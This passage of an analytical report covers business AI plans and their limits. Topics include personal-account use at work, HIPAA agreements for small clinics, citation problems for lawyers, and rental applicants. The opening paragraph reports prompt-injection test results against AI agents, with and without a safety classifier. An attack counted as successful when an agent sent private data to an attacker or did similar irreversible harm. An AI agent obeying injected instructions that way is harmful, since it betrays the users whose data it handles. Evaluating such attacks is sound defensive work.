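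Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something irreversible and harmful, such as sending private data to the attacker. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which OpenAI has since updated, 5.83% succeeded.

But only 0.09% of the attacks on the same Claude models succeeded in bypass mode, without the classifier. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves, so customers with access to those models would have it on any plan. The test is a poor measure of how much the classifier adds, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

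### Work done in personal accounts

Employees who use a personal account work outside the company's controls. Suppose the furniture maker pays for ChatGPT Enterprise, but its clerk pastes a supplier's email into a free account and asks whether the new bank details look genuine. The company has no log of the question or the answer and cannot set how long OpenAI keeps them. OpenAI may also train its models on the conversation unless the clerk has opted out. If the payment goes to a fraudster, the auditor can see that the clerk approved it, but not the AI advice behind the approval.

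OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* describes how people can stay signed in to both a work and a personal ChatGPT account and switch between them. Each account keeps its own chats and files. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can turn switching off, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a network control that restricts staff to approved workspaces. Staff could probably still get around these controls by using a phone on a mobile connection or another vendor's chatbot.

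Making the approved account easier to use may work better. An Enterprise workspace can add people automatically when they sign in with a company email address, though the company pays for each new seat. Tighter controls can lead people to use personal accounts instead. For example, a buyer who needs today's timber price may well open one if Lockdown Mode has blocked live browsing.

Surveys of executives are a poor way to measure how much employees use personal AI accounts for work, because managers can report only the use they know about. Network records would show visits to those accounts from office computers but not from employees' phones. An anonymous staff survey could cover both, if people answered honestly. Until companies measure this use, their figures for the share of AI work that people approve are probably too high, because they leave out work done in personal accounts.

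In the smallest firms, the owner's personal account may be the work account. All the firm's AI records are then on a consumer plan, and the owner can delete them at any time.

### Who has much to lose and little buying power

Small American clinics may be the worst served by these plans. HIPAA generally requires a clinic to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any vendor that handles patient information for it. OpenAI doesn't offer one with self-serve ChatGPT Business and tells customers who need it to negotiate a contract. Anthropic offers one on its Enterprise plan, but a clinic with four employees would have to pay for the minimum of 20 seats. Regulation led vendors to offer these agreements, but they sell them on terms that suit larger organisations. A small clinic might do better with a specialist medical product, if the vendor accepts small customers.

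Solo lawyers are also heavily exposed, since by some counts they and small firms account for most filings that draw sanctions. But they lose less by going without the expensive plans, because an audit log doesn't reveal that a case is invented. They need a citation checker, and some are free.

People who represent themselves in court are in a harder position because law firms' demand for verification has mostly produced separate legal products, which someone using a free chatbot may never hear of. Better models seem to have helped these litigants more than those products have, judging by the recent fall in false citations.

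Some of the people most affected by AI tools aren't customers. A rejected rental applicant can't choose the landlord's AI plan, see the logs or threaten to buy from someone else. Business controls may even work against the applicant, because whoever sets the retention period decides how long the evidence lasts. If a landlord compares applications in ChatGPT Enterprise in March and the applicant complains in May, the compliance logs will be gone unless the landlord downloaded them. The chat may survive, depending on the landlord's retention policy.

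A tenant needs a right that doesn't depend on what the landlord bought, such as the right to ask for a human review in Colorado's new act. That right may not apply if the landlord used a general chatbot, because the act excludes some of them.
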